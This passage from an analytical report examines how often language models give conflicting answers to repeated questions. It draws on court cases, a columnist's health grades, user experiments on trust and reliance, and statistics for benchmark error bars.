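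The link between consistency and mistakes appeared only when comparing models with one another. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not clearly more prone to mistakes. The finding therefore rests on ten models that differ in many other ways, and the study was observational. Much of the association comes from one of the 12 tests, which asks a model to judge an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to say yes could also get a higher consistency score without understanding the concept any better, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from understanding. The result is a good reason not to let a model be the only reviewer of its own work, but it does not show that a model with stable reruns makes more mistakes.

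### Training models to be consistent

Some developers would like to train models to answer consistently, especially for tasks like explaining company policy, where every customer should get the same information. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether a man or a woman was asking.

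Their method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each pair of questions, and the software scores them and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely in future. The score is

*R* = α*H* + β*F*, with α + β = 1.

*H* is the entropy of the symbols within one answer, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers use it to measure how informative the text is. *F* is 1 minus the scaled difference in entropy between the answers for the man and the woman, so it is highest when the two entropies match. The weights α and β set the balance between the two goals.

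Before training, the job answers had an average entropy of 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. After training, both averages were 4.56. The gap between men and women for investment answers shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither original gap was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so there was little clear inconsistency to remove.

This entropy also captures almost nothing about what an answer recommends. "Sell the shares and keep the house" and "keep the shares and sell the house" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy apart from the effect of a capital letter. Prabhune and colleagues did not measure accuracy, compare the advice itself, or test whether identical reruns agreed more often. The training made one statistic of the text more similar, which does not show that it made the advice consistent.

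A reward that did measure agreement in meaning would carry a different risk, because it would be highest when the model always gave the same answer, true or not. On the 70/30 questions above, ten runs would all agree only about 3 percent of the time, so a user who asked one ten times would almost always see the model's uncertainty. A model trained always to give its favored answer would be right more often, but its remaining errors would show no disagreement between runs. A developer who checked only accuracy and consistency would see both improve and could miss that rerunning a question no longer exposes errors.

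One way to reduce this risk is to reward agreement only among correct runs, as Yu and colleagues do. That requires questions with known answers, but Prabhune and colleagues chose to study advice because it often has no single right answer.

Li and colleagues instead trained models to vary their answers more, by fine-tuning them on several wordings of each correct answer. They had noticed that a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12 percent of its false answers on a reading-comprehension test, so semantic entropy missed those errors. On general-knowledge questions, their method raised the Llama model's error-detection score from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For a Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning improved the score almost as much as their method did, so the varied wording did not always explain the gain.

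The Llama result suggests that training can bring back hidden disagreement between runs, so training for consistency could plausibly remove it. To test this directly, researchers would have to train a model for consistency and count how many of its wrong answers still vary between runs.

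## Case reports of people who asked again

Two American judges and a newspaper columnist have published accounts of asking an assistant the same question more than once. One judge distrusted the assistant because its replies differed, while the other came to see the differences as a point in its favor. The columnist concluded that the product was not ready for the public. They disagree partly because they asked different questions, with replies that varied by a fraction of a percent in one case and by most of the grading scale in another.

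### Three figures for one investment

Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust, objected that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas instead of selling it. To estimate his loss, his expert witness, Charles Ranson, assumed that the house had sold in 2004 and that $250,000 had gone into a Vanguard index fund. Ranson testified that he had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. He could not recall what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used, or explain how it arrived at an answer.

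The judge, who sat in a New York court for wills and estates, then asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021 (Schopf, 2024, *In re Weber*). It answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were small but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

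The highest and lowest figures differ by about $2,800, or 0.3 percent. They correspond to annual returns of about 8.66 and 8.64 percent, so a slightly different starting price or a rounded rate of return would be enough to produce the gap. The cause is unknown because the decision gives only the totals. Another of Copilot's replies refers to information it can find for the user. If it searched the web for fund prices, the model may have received different text on each computer, in which case these were not strictly reruns.

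The judge's suspicion is reasonable for a calculation. A spreadsheet with the same prices and the same formula returns the same total to the cent, so three different totals mean Copilot did not use the same inputs and method each time. But the gap between the totals doesn't show how far any of them was from the correct total. Nobody testified about whether Copilot's calculations accounted for fund fees or taxes, and three matching totals could all have left them out.

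The gap was also small compared with the errors in Ranson's own work. He allowed $20,000 for closing costs on the imagined sale, while those on the real sale were $38,070. He started the damages in 2004, although the trust did not acquire the house until 2008, and he ignored the $485,000 it eventually sold for. Schopf had already rejected the testimony for reasons like these. He had also found no proof that the aunt breached her duties, so there were no damages to calculate and the Copilot figures did not decide the case.

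Schopf nevertheless used them to rule that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by artificial intelligence before introducing it, and that the court should first hold a *Frye* hearing, which tests whether experts in the field generally accept the method. He contrasted Copilot with DNA-analysis software that New York's highest court had allowed after a hearing on its formulas and the published research behind it.

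Ranson's inability to describe what he did justifies the rule better than the three totals do, because a hearing lets the other side examine the prompt, the sources and the method, which rerunning the question cannot do. The rule may not cover a witness who only uses a chatbot to check his own sums, since Schopf defined AI-assisted documents separately from AI-generated ones. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* repeats a simpler objection from the law professor Eric Goldman, that it makes no sense for an expert witness to outsource the expertise he was hired for.

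Schopf also asked Copilot "are you reliable", and it replied "You bet", with advice to check critical matters with experts. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should always verify them first. He took these replies as a sign that Copilot's developers recognize the need for human supervision. The replies are weak evidence of Copilot's accuracy, because a model generates statements about its own reliability in the same way as any other text. The decision gives one reply to each question, and those replies could also have changed on a rerun.

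### Thirty definitions of one phrase

Five weeks earlier, Judge Newsom had published a more favorable view of the same behavior. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that its earlier decisions required the longer sentence. All three judges on the panel thought those decisions were wrong but had to follow them.

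Newsom wrote separately about what the phrase ordinarily means. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, then Claude, then Claude again. Claude's first reply listed handcuffs, straps and restraining jackets as examples of devices. Its second was shorter and listed only handcuffs. He wrote that the difference "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". A printed dictionary gives the same definition at every reading, and he worried that the model did not accurately reflect how people use the phrase.

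He adds in a footnote that he asked Claude the second time in the same chat. The model's input therefore included its first answer, so the surprise that started his inquiry did not come from an independent rerun.

His next test was better designed. On August 9, 2024, he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The replies varied in length and examples, but all described a tangible means of restraint, such as holding, tying or locking up. One of his law clerks also ran the question at temperature zero through OpenAI's developer tools and got much the same definition.

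Newsom gave two reasons to stop worrying about the variation between replies. First, these services add some random variation by default. Second, if someone could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the answers would differ in their details but share a common core, which he considers the ordinary meaning. On that view, some variation between replies would make the models better guides to ordinary speech.

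This is a sensible response to the replies he received, but they showed text variation rather than instability, because none of the thirty contradicted another about whether restraint has to be physical. His experiment therefore doesn't help a judge decide what to do when two runs reach opposite conclusions.

Thirty replies are also too few to rule out conflicts that he did not see. Even if ten runs of a model agree, up to about 26 percent of its runs could conflict. Pooling all thirty lowers the limit to about 10 percent for someone who picks one of the three models at random. Cicek told The Brighter Side of News that several of the hypotheses in his ten-run test came out five times true and five times false. An even split like that would almost certainly have appeared in ten runs if the question had allowed one, but a request for a definition has no yes or no answers to count.

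The court had to decide a narrower question, whether a robber physically restrains a cashier by pointing a gun across a counter. Newsom acknowledges that other researchers ask models to apply a phrase to the facts, while he asked only what it means. In his appendix, all ten of Gemini's replies open with the same sentence, which defines the phrase as another person or an object restricting someone's freedom of movement against their will. That sentence alone seems to cover the cashier, but the examples after it mostly involve force, bonds or locked doors, which suggests that the phrase does not. A model that had to give a verdict could rely on either the definition or the examples. In the 500 appeal cases described above, models that had to name a winner often gave conflicting answers.

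The examples also vary on blocking someone's path, which four of Claude's ten replies list as a form of physical restraint. Three mention only objects or barriers, and the other three mention neither. Rosenbaum cites decisions by two other appeals courts that upheld the longer sentence where robbers had blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. A judge in a similar case could get a definition from Claude that supports the longer sentence on one run but not on the next.

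The analogy with ordinary speech also needs a comparison that Newsom did not make, between how much the models' replies vary and how much people's do. He was confident that people surveyed on the street would not keep giving the same answer word for word. But Gemini opened with the same 19-word sentence all ten times, so by his own standard its replies varied too little to resemble those of a crowd.

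### A heart graded from F to B

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health a decade of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The product answers questions using a person's own health records and was then open only to people from a waiting list. He asked it to score his heart health, and it gave him an F. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* (2026) dates his column to January 26, 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

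After he connected his medical records and asked for a grade from A to F, the result rose to a D. Both the data and the wording were new, so that change is not evidence of instability. But when he asked again, he got a C, and further attempts gave grades from F to B. Claude, which had first given him a C, gave grades from C to B minus.

Fowler's doctor rejected the F grade and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably would not pay for an extra fitness test to prove the assistant wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and the randomness "totally unacceptable". He warned that such grades could frighten healthy people and falsely reassure unhealthy ones.

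OpenAI said it could not replicate the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make the responses more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary.

Neither company's reply settles much. Fowler does not report how many times OpenAI tried or whose records it used, and a test on another person's data would have been a different question. Anthropic's statement is true of any assistant that samples its answers, but it does not explain why the assistant should offer a grade it cannot repeat. Fowler asks why the two products didn't decline to grade him, as both declined to answer when he asked at what age he might die.

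Random sampling was probably not the only cause. Fowler noticed that ChatGPT did not retain his age, his gender and some recent vital signs between conversations, and that it sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis. The healthy range for many heart measurements depends on age and sex, so a model without those facts can grade the same data differently.

There is also no standard A-to-F scale for heart health, so the model has to decide how much each measurement counts. ChatGPT-4 also chose its own weights when it improvised risk scores for chest pain, and those weights changed between sessions. Much of Fowler's poor grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. The watch only estimates VO2 max, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can be an average of 13 percent too low. A grade that relies heavily on this estimate can change a lot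 if the model gives the estimate less weight on the next run.

The column reports the range of grades but not how often each one appeared, so "F to B" could describe an even spread or mostly Cs with one F and one B. A range can only widen as someone keeps asking, so Claude's may be narrower partly because Fowler asked it fewer times. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* states that he got a different grade each time, which is more than he claimed.

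If ChatGPT had given an F every time, Fowler would have had one less reason to doubt it. He needed a doctor who knew him to show that the F was wrong.

### ChatGPT Health since January

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* said the company planned to open the product to all users within weeks. It opened to American adults on July 23. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, and extensive testing by physicians with connected health data. Physician consultants found gains in accuracy, clarity and completeness, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users*. OpenAI warns in the July announcement that ChatGPT can still make mistakes, but does not say whether it now gives the same answer to a repeated question.

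Fowler's grades therefore come from a trial version on older models and may not describe the current product, but that announcement does not show that OpenAI fixed the problem. Nick Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute who led a study of health chatbots published in April, acknowledged that the models he tested were outdated. He told WTOP News, in *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026), that he had not yet seen anyone audit the current ones.

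Some of the new features add ways for the same question to get different replies. By default, ChatGPT now asks permission before it uses connected records, so a user who agrees once and refuses the next time gives the model different information. Conversations about health can also create memories that personalize later chats, so when someone asks for a grade a second time, the model may also receive information from the first conversation. To repeat Fowler's test fairly, a user would have to grant the same permission and use a temporary chat, which creates no memories, every time.

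The data can also differ between devices. The product reached Android phones in November, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some measurements, such as a device's own sleep score, may be missing or calculated differently. Two people with similar habits but different watches could get different grades even from a model that always grades the same data the same way.

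### When a different reply is a different answer

The two judges disagreed mainly about how much replies can differ before the difference matters. Schopf counted any variation. By that rule, Fowler's grades fail, and Newsom's definitions would too, since no two of the thirty match word for word. Newsom looked for a common core. Fowler's grades also fail by that rule, but Copilot's three totals would pass because they all lie within 0.3 percent of one another.

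Newsom's approach is better for deciding whether replies conflict, because it ignores differences that wouldn't matter to the reader. Its weakness is that he identified the core after reading the replies, and the core matched what he already thought the phrase meant. A stricter version would set the tolerance beforehand, perhaps 1 percent for an investment total and zero for a yes-or-no answer.

A single well-documented case can prove that a product behaved a certain way at least once. Newsom's is the most useful of the three for this because he printed all thirty replies, so anyone can count the examples he did not discuss. Cases can also expose failures that controlled studies exclude by design. Researchers normally send a model identical text on every run, so such a study would not have caught an app that sometimes dropped the patient's age.

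Case reports cannot show how often answers conflict. Consistent answers are less newsworthy, so published accounts probably overstate the problem. Cases can also support opposite conclusions. MedCity News paired Fowler's column with an account from the same week by Amy Gleason, an adviser to the federal agency that runs Medicare. A clinical trial had rejected Gleason's 27-year-old daughter because she had ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT Health read the daughter's records and replied that she probably had a milder condition that would not exclude her. The article does not say whether the trial's doctors agreed or whether Gleason asked again. People who get good news have little reason to ask again, so a success story like this may depend on an answer that a second run would have contradicted.

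## User experiments on how people read conflicting answers

A chat assistant normally shows one answer, without indicating whether another run would give a conflicting one. Newsom, Schopf and Fowler saw the differences only because they asked again, and they drew different conclusions from them. In controlled experiments, researchers have shown conflicting answers to larger groups. Some measured *trust* (what people believed about the assistant), and others measured *reliance* (whether people followed its answer). Lower trust or reliance improves decisions only if people become more skeptical of wrong answers than of right ones.

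### What surveys and chat logs record

The available surveys and chat logs describe how people deal with answers they recognize as wrong, but they do not measure how often people rerun a question.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examines students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students often noticed wrong or contradictory answers and expressed frustration or asked for a correction. In one example, ChatGPT apologized and named an option that contradicted its earlier reply. Complaining in the same chat adds to the model's input, unlike rerunning the original question, so a student who gets a new answer this way can't tell whether the model was unstable or the objection caused the change.

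*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, on how false answers had affected their trust. Among the 187 who used language models, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a minor drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Some in the last group apparently lost trust during the survey itself, after seeing an example of a false answer. One wrote that every answer they had ever received now felt unsafe.

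In the same survey, 38 percent said they always check a model's answers, 51 percent said they check selectively and 11 percent said they never do. These figures probably overstate how much people check, since some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues asked about errors rather than conflicts between runs, so their results do not show how people would react to two opposite answers.

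In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the problems users described into seven categories. An average of 61.3 percent fell into the "valid and reliable" category, which covers false statements and poor performance as well as inconsistency, so most of that share may have nothing to do with conflicting answers. One user compared ChatGPT to throwing something at a trash can from across the room, which saves time if it goes in and wastes time if it misses. Because the posts come from people who chose to write about chatbots, they can't show what share of all users have had these problems.

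### One answer against ten

The experiment closest to rerunning a question is that of Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students and most from computer science. Each person got one of four questions:

- Who invented the lightbulb?
- Which of three women has an elder brother? (a logic puzzle)
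- Is Jupiter denser than Saturn, and why?
- What is the most effective way for a senior engineer to keep a healthy work-life balance?

Participants first answered the question themselves. They then reconsidered it with one GPT-4 answer, with ten, and with another ten that had similar passages highlighted in color. The order varied between participants. The model ran at temperature 1, and the researchers told participants to imagine that they had asked the same question ten times. Participants had up to two minutes to read the single answer and up to four for the ten answers without highlighting. After each condition, they filled in questionnaires on their workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

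The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of the questionnaires. In interviews, however, participants described strong and opposite reactions.

One participant who saw conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw ten varied answers about the lightbulb, took the variety as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable" and could find lesser-known facts. The variation also made the system seem more human to some, because a person asked the same thing ten times would not use the same words each time.

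Agreement among answers had a more predictable effect than conflict. All ten answers to the Jupiter question reached the same conclusion, and one participant said that in such a case "I wouldn't even check Google." Another inferred that the model was drawing on a reliable source. The conclusion was correct, but the answers' agreement did not prove it.

The logic puzzle shows how the same habit can go wrong. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Of the ten answers printed in the paper, eight open with Keira and two with Clarissa, though two of the eight later name Clarissa in their working. A reader who counted the opening sentences would have chosen Keira, but reading the reasoning could have revealed the error. Swoopes and colleagues ask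 what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, which is what happens in their own example. They report ratings and interviews, but not whether the ten answers helped anyone solve the puzzle.

### What a sample of 19 cannot rule out

With 19 people, a simple comparison of each person's scores in two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation of the differences between those scores. It would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about three times in four. Even if the average change had been zero, the 95 percent confidence interval would have extended almost half a standard deviation in each direction. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, a modest loss of trust or a modest gain.

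Even with a larger sample, averaging the groups could hide how people react to instability. The ten answers agreed on Jupiter but conflicted on the logic puzzle, so seeing ten could have raised trust in one group and lowered it in the other. To measure the reaction to instability, researchers would have to compare ten agreeing answers with ten conflicting ones, with enough people in each group.

The researchers also compared people who had received different questions and found several differences with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. They warn that these may be misleading. They tested many questionnaire items, and about one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05 when there is no real difference. Most of these tests also compared reactions to different questions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of seeing ten answers instead of one.

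Later work has overstated the study's findings. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that a single response encourages undue trust. This was the study's hypothesis, and some of the interviews support it, but the questionnaires do not.

### Two or three passages about Nobel laureates

A larger experiment controlled whether the answers agreed. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then showed each person one, two or three passages from an assistant called Infomigo, each naming either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany.

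The researchers asked GPT-3.5 repeatedly until they had a right answer and a wrong one. They edited the two to give parallel details and made reworded versions of each. Participants therefore saw simulated reruns that differed in conclusion but not in length or style. The researchers assigned 18 people to each of 14 combinations and orders of right and wrong answers.

Afterwards, participants rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale and answered three comprehension questions. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower, by 0.16 standard deviations according to the paper, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.23. That interval looks too narrow, since a difference measured in standard deviations with 252 people should have one about three times as wide. The figure is more likely a fraction of the rating scale's full range, which would make the drop about one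 point.

The effect on comprehension is less certain. People who saw conflicting passages scored about the same on average as those who saw consistent ones. The researchers found a benefit of 0.13 for conflicting passages only after they adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. If this figure is also a fraction of the full range, it equals about 13 percentage points.

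That adjustment is hard to interpret for people who saw two passages. Whenever the two conflicted, exactly one was right, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of having one right and one wrong passage. Some participants did say the conflict made them read more carefully, including one who wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". For people who saw three passages, the conflict had no significant effect on comprehension. Many of them seem to have followed the majority, including one who was confident in the answer "Germany" because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

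### Following good and bad advice

The most useful data in *One vs. Many* come from people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Lee and colleagues counted how many of them switched to the AI's answer, which measures reliance directly. When three passages split two to one, the researchers treated the majority answer as the AI's. The table combines these counts.

| Participant's first answer | AI's answer | Switched when all passages agreed, or there was only one | Switched when passages split two to one |
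|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right | Wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone gave up their own answer, whether or not it was correct. When a single passage dissented, people were much more willing to keep theirs. But the dissent made them less likely to follow right and wrong advice by almost the same amount, so there is no sign that it helped them tell right advice from wrong. The 69 percent comes from only 16 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points in either direction.

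If visible disagreement reduces reliance equally whether the model is right or wrong, its value depends on who is right when the user and the model differ. If the model is right in 80 of 100 such cases, then at the rates in the table, a dissenting passage would stop about 19 people from correcting an error and about 5 from adopting one. If the model is right in only 20 of the 100, those numbers are reversed. Showing disagreement can therefore make decisions worse when the model's majority answer is reliable.

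Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by resampling their data to simulate models with accuracies from 50 to 98 percent. Two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level, and three reduced it at nearly every level, possibly because readers skimmed or went with the majority answer. They recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90 percent accurate and two when it is less accurate.

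The threshold is too precise for the evidence. It comes from one question with two competing answers, and participants knew they would see several passages and why. Someone who gets a conflicting answer by chance, perhaps days after acting on the first, may react differently.

People also misunderstood why the answers differed. Some thought the AI was confused by conflicting sources or had retrieved the wrong entry from a database. Someone who believes the model looked up a wrong fact may expect it to find the right one next time, and so may prefer the latest reply to the first. They would have less reason to do so if they knew that the model samples its answers.

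### Contradictions within one answer

A single answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied contradictions within and between answers, but only their small interview study covered those between answers.

In June 2024, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in 9 of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants saw ChatGPT change its answer when they asked the same or a similar question again, or when they challenged it. One said, "Since it doesn't answer these simple questions consistently, I don't trust it as much." Another noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, and reached the correct answer after three more rounds of questions, checking the details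 one by one.

The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. In 47 repeated tasks, participants corrected only three wrong answers, and in two of those cases ChatGPT had switched to the right answer itself. Participants' confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. The reasons they gave included ChatGPT repeating its answer, which made them more confident, and changing it, which made them less so. The follow-up prompts raised confidence much more often than they led to a correction, but the sample was small and the prompts were not reruns of the same question.

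The main experiment, with 308 people, examined single answers. Each participant answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. They measured reliance as the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

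| What Theta showed | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers already seemed plausible. The researchers also counted matching Theta's answer as reliance even when the participant would have chosen the same answer without it. The switching measure in *One vs. Many* avoids this problem.

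Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants were correct in 37 percent of the cases where they clicked on one and 24 percent of the cases where they didn't. People who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

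Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it did not.

This difference is substantial, but there are reasons not to apply it to conflicting runs. Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random but noticed them in three of the answers, so the comparison is also between different questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions would also have made people reject correct answers.

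The second is that the contradictions gave the reader the facts needed to correct the answer. Anyone who divided 213 by 430 would get about half. Two other answers also included the animal or the percentages that disproved them. By contrast, when two runs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the reader learns that one is wrong but not which. Even with the disproof provided, about 70 percent of participants gave Theta's answer. With no explanation, the figure was about 73 percent, so the contradictions may have done little more than cancel the persuasive effect of the explanations.

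### Interfaces that show several answers

To compare long answers by hand, a reader has to remember each one while reading the next. In *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024), five regular users of language models, including two language researchers, checked biographies and histories that GPT-3 had written. Each user generated up to five versions. One said they would tend to trust the model if the first three agreed, and that even if ten were available, they would read only three, picked at random.

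Participants also differed in what they treated as a warning that a claim might be wrong. Two accepted a claim if more answers supported it than contradicted it. One rejected any claim that another answer contradicted, but didn't mind if some answers omitted it. Another rejected claims that appeared in only a few answers, even when nothing contradicted them. Two people could therefore read the same five answers and disagree about which claims to believe.

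The system that Cheng and colleagues built automatically splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against other runs, and marks how much support it has. If a user selects the claim that someone is a footballer, the system turns it into a question about that person's profession and finds what the other runs gave instead. The user can edit the text and check again. Ten people tried the system, and they often searched the other runs for evidence. The researchers concluded that it helped people verify text. A test this small can support a claim that the tool is usable, but it is weak evidence about how many more errors people would catch.

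This kind of software has to judge which differences people would consider important. Wu and colleagues also scored the overall consistency of ten answers to each prompt. The best automatic measures had a correlation of about 0.8 with human judgments. A simpler measure of sentence similarity matched people's ratings better than semantic entropy did. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest, so the averages leave out some of the disagreement between readers. The researchers did not examine whether the differences would change anyone's trust.

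Reif and colleagues tested a different display in April 2026. Their tool, GROVE, merges many answers into a diagram in which shared words form thick paths and differences appear as branches. They first interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. Most knew that one answer could mislead them and read several, often five to ten, to get an impression. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find rare behavior. Because these are specialists, their habits are weak evidence of how often ordinary users ask again.

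Three experiments then compared the diagram with a plain list, using descriptions of monsters and places for an imaginary game.

| Task | People with results for both displays | More accurate display | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Diagram | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 | List | 5.7 points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

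For the first task, the researchers counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the more varied one, although the temperatures differed by only 0.1. An increase that small does not necessarily produce a more varied set, so some of the judgments marked wrong may have been reasonable.

The results suggest that a diagram could help someone notice that answers vary, but that reading the actual answers would work better after that. Noticing that two medical or legal answers conflict is useful only if the reader can find the sentence where they differ. Reif and colleagues measured how well people understood a collection of fictional descriptions, but did not ask them to decide which answer was true or whether to trust the model.

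### Choosing the answer one prefers

One participant in the one-versus-ten study said that seeing more answers increased trust because "I can always find some information that I really approve of." The question was about work-life balance, so it is reasonable and mostly harmless to pick whichever suggestion suits one's own life, such as exercise or fixed working hours, but picking answers this way is risky when the question has a correct answer.

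Some participants in *One vs. Many* used the passages to support their own answers to a factual question. One reasoned that their earlier answer might be correct because one of the two passages matched it. Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. Participants could not generate more passages, so the experiment did not test whether people keep asking until they get the answer they want.

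Repeating a question until the wanted answer appears would make almost any answer easy to get, provided the model gives it occasionally. Suppose a model answers yes on 10 percent of runs and no on the rest. The chance of at least one yes is 41 percent in five runs, 65 percent in ten and 88 percent in twenty. Someone who wants a yes and stops at the first one will usually get it, and may remember only that the model answered yes.

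When someone reruns a question until the model answers yes, that final yes is weak evidence that yes is correct, because the person would have kept going after a no. If the model answered no eight times first, eight of the nine replies support no. An interface that showed only the latest reply would hide that record, while keeping all nine in view would at least make it hard to overlook. To measure how much this matters, researchers could record people's opinions, let them rerun questions freely, and compare where they stop when the first reply agrees with them and when it does not.

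## Whether work that relies on model answers can be repeated

A researcher can run a model several times and publish only the most favorable result, a practice that Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, call "G-hacking". Even an honest researcher who runs the model once gets only one of the results the model could have produced. This matters for benchmark scores, for labels that models assign to research data, and for published tests of chatbots.

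### Two sources of error in a score

A benchmark score is a model's average mark on a fixed set of questions. It could change if the model answered the same questions again, and also if the test's creators had picked different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two effects. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

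*V* measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over all questions. Running each question more times shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Running every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

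Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier way to remove *W*. On true-or-false questions, the model would then always get right a question it gets right 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, and always get wrong one it gets right 40 percent of the time. *W* falls to zero, but *V* rises to 1/4, which equals the total for one run at temperature 1, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

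### Two models one point apart

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Model A always gets 510 right and 90 wrong, while model B always gets 500 right and 100 wrong. Each model has an even chance of answering each of its other 400 questions correctly. Their expected scores are 71 and 70 percent.

The 400 uncertain questions give each score a standard deviation of 10 questions, or one point. The gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so B scores higher than A in about 23 percent of single-run comparisons.

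| Runs averaged for each model | Chance that B scores higher | 95% interval for the gap on these questions | 95% interval for A's score on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | ± 2.8 points | ± 2.8 points |
| 2 | 15% | ± 2.0 | ± 2.4 |
| 5 | 6% | ± 1.2 | ± 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.2% | ± 0.7 | ± 2.1 |

The last column barely narrows after the second run because it includes the error from the choice of questions. To judge whether A would also win on new questions, researchers should compare the models question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which cancels out much of that error.

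*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a formula for planning such a comparison. An 80 percent chance of detecting a gap *g* takes about 16*s*²/*g*² runs per model, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. For A and B, that is 16 runs each. A two-point gap would take four runs per model, and a half-point gap would take 64.
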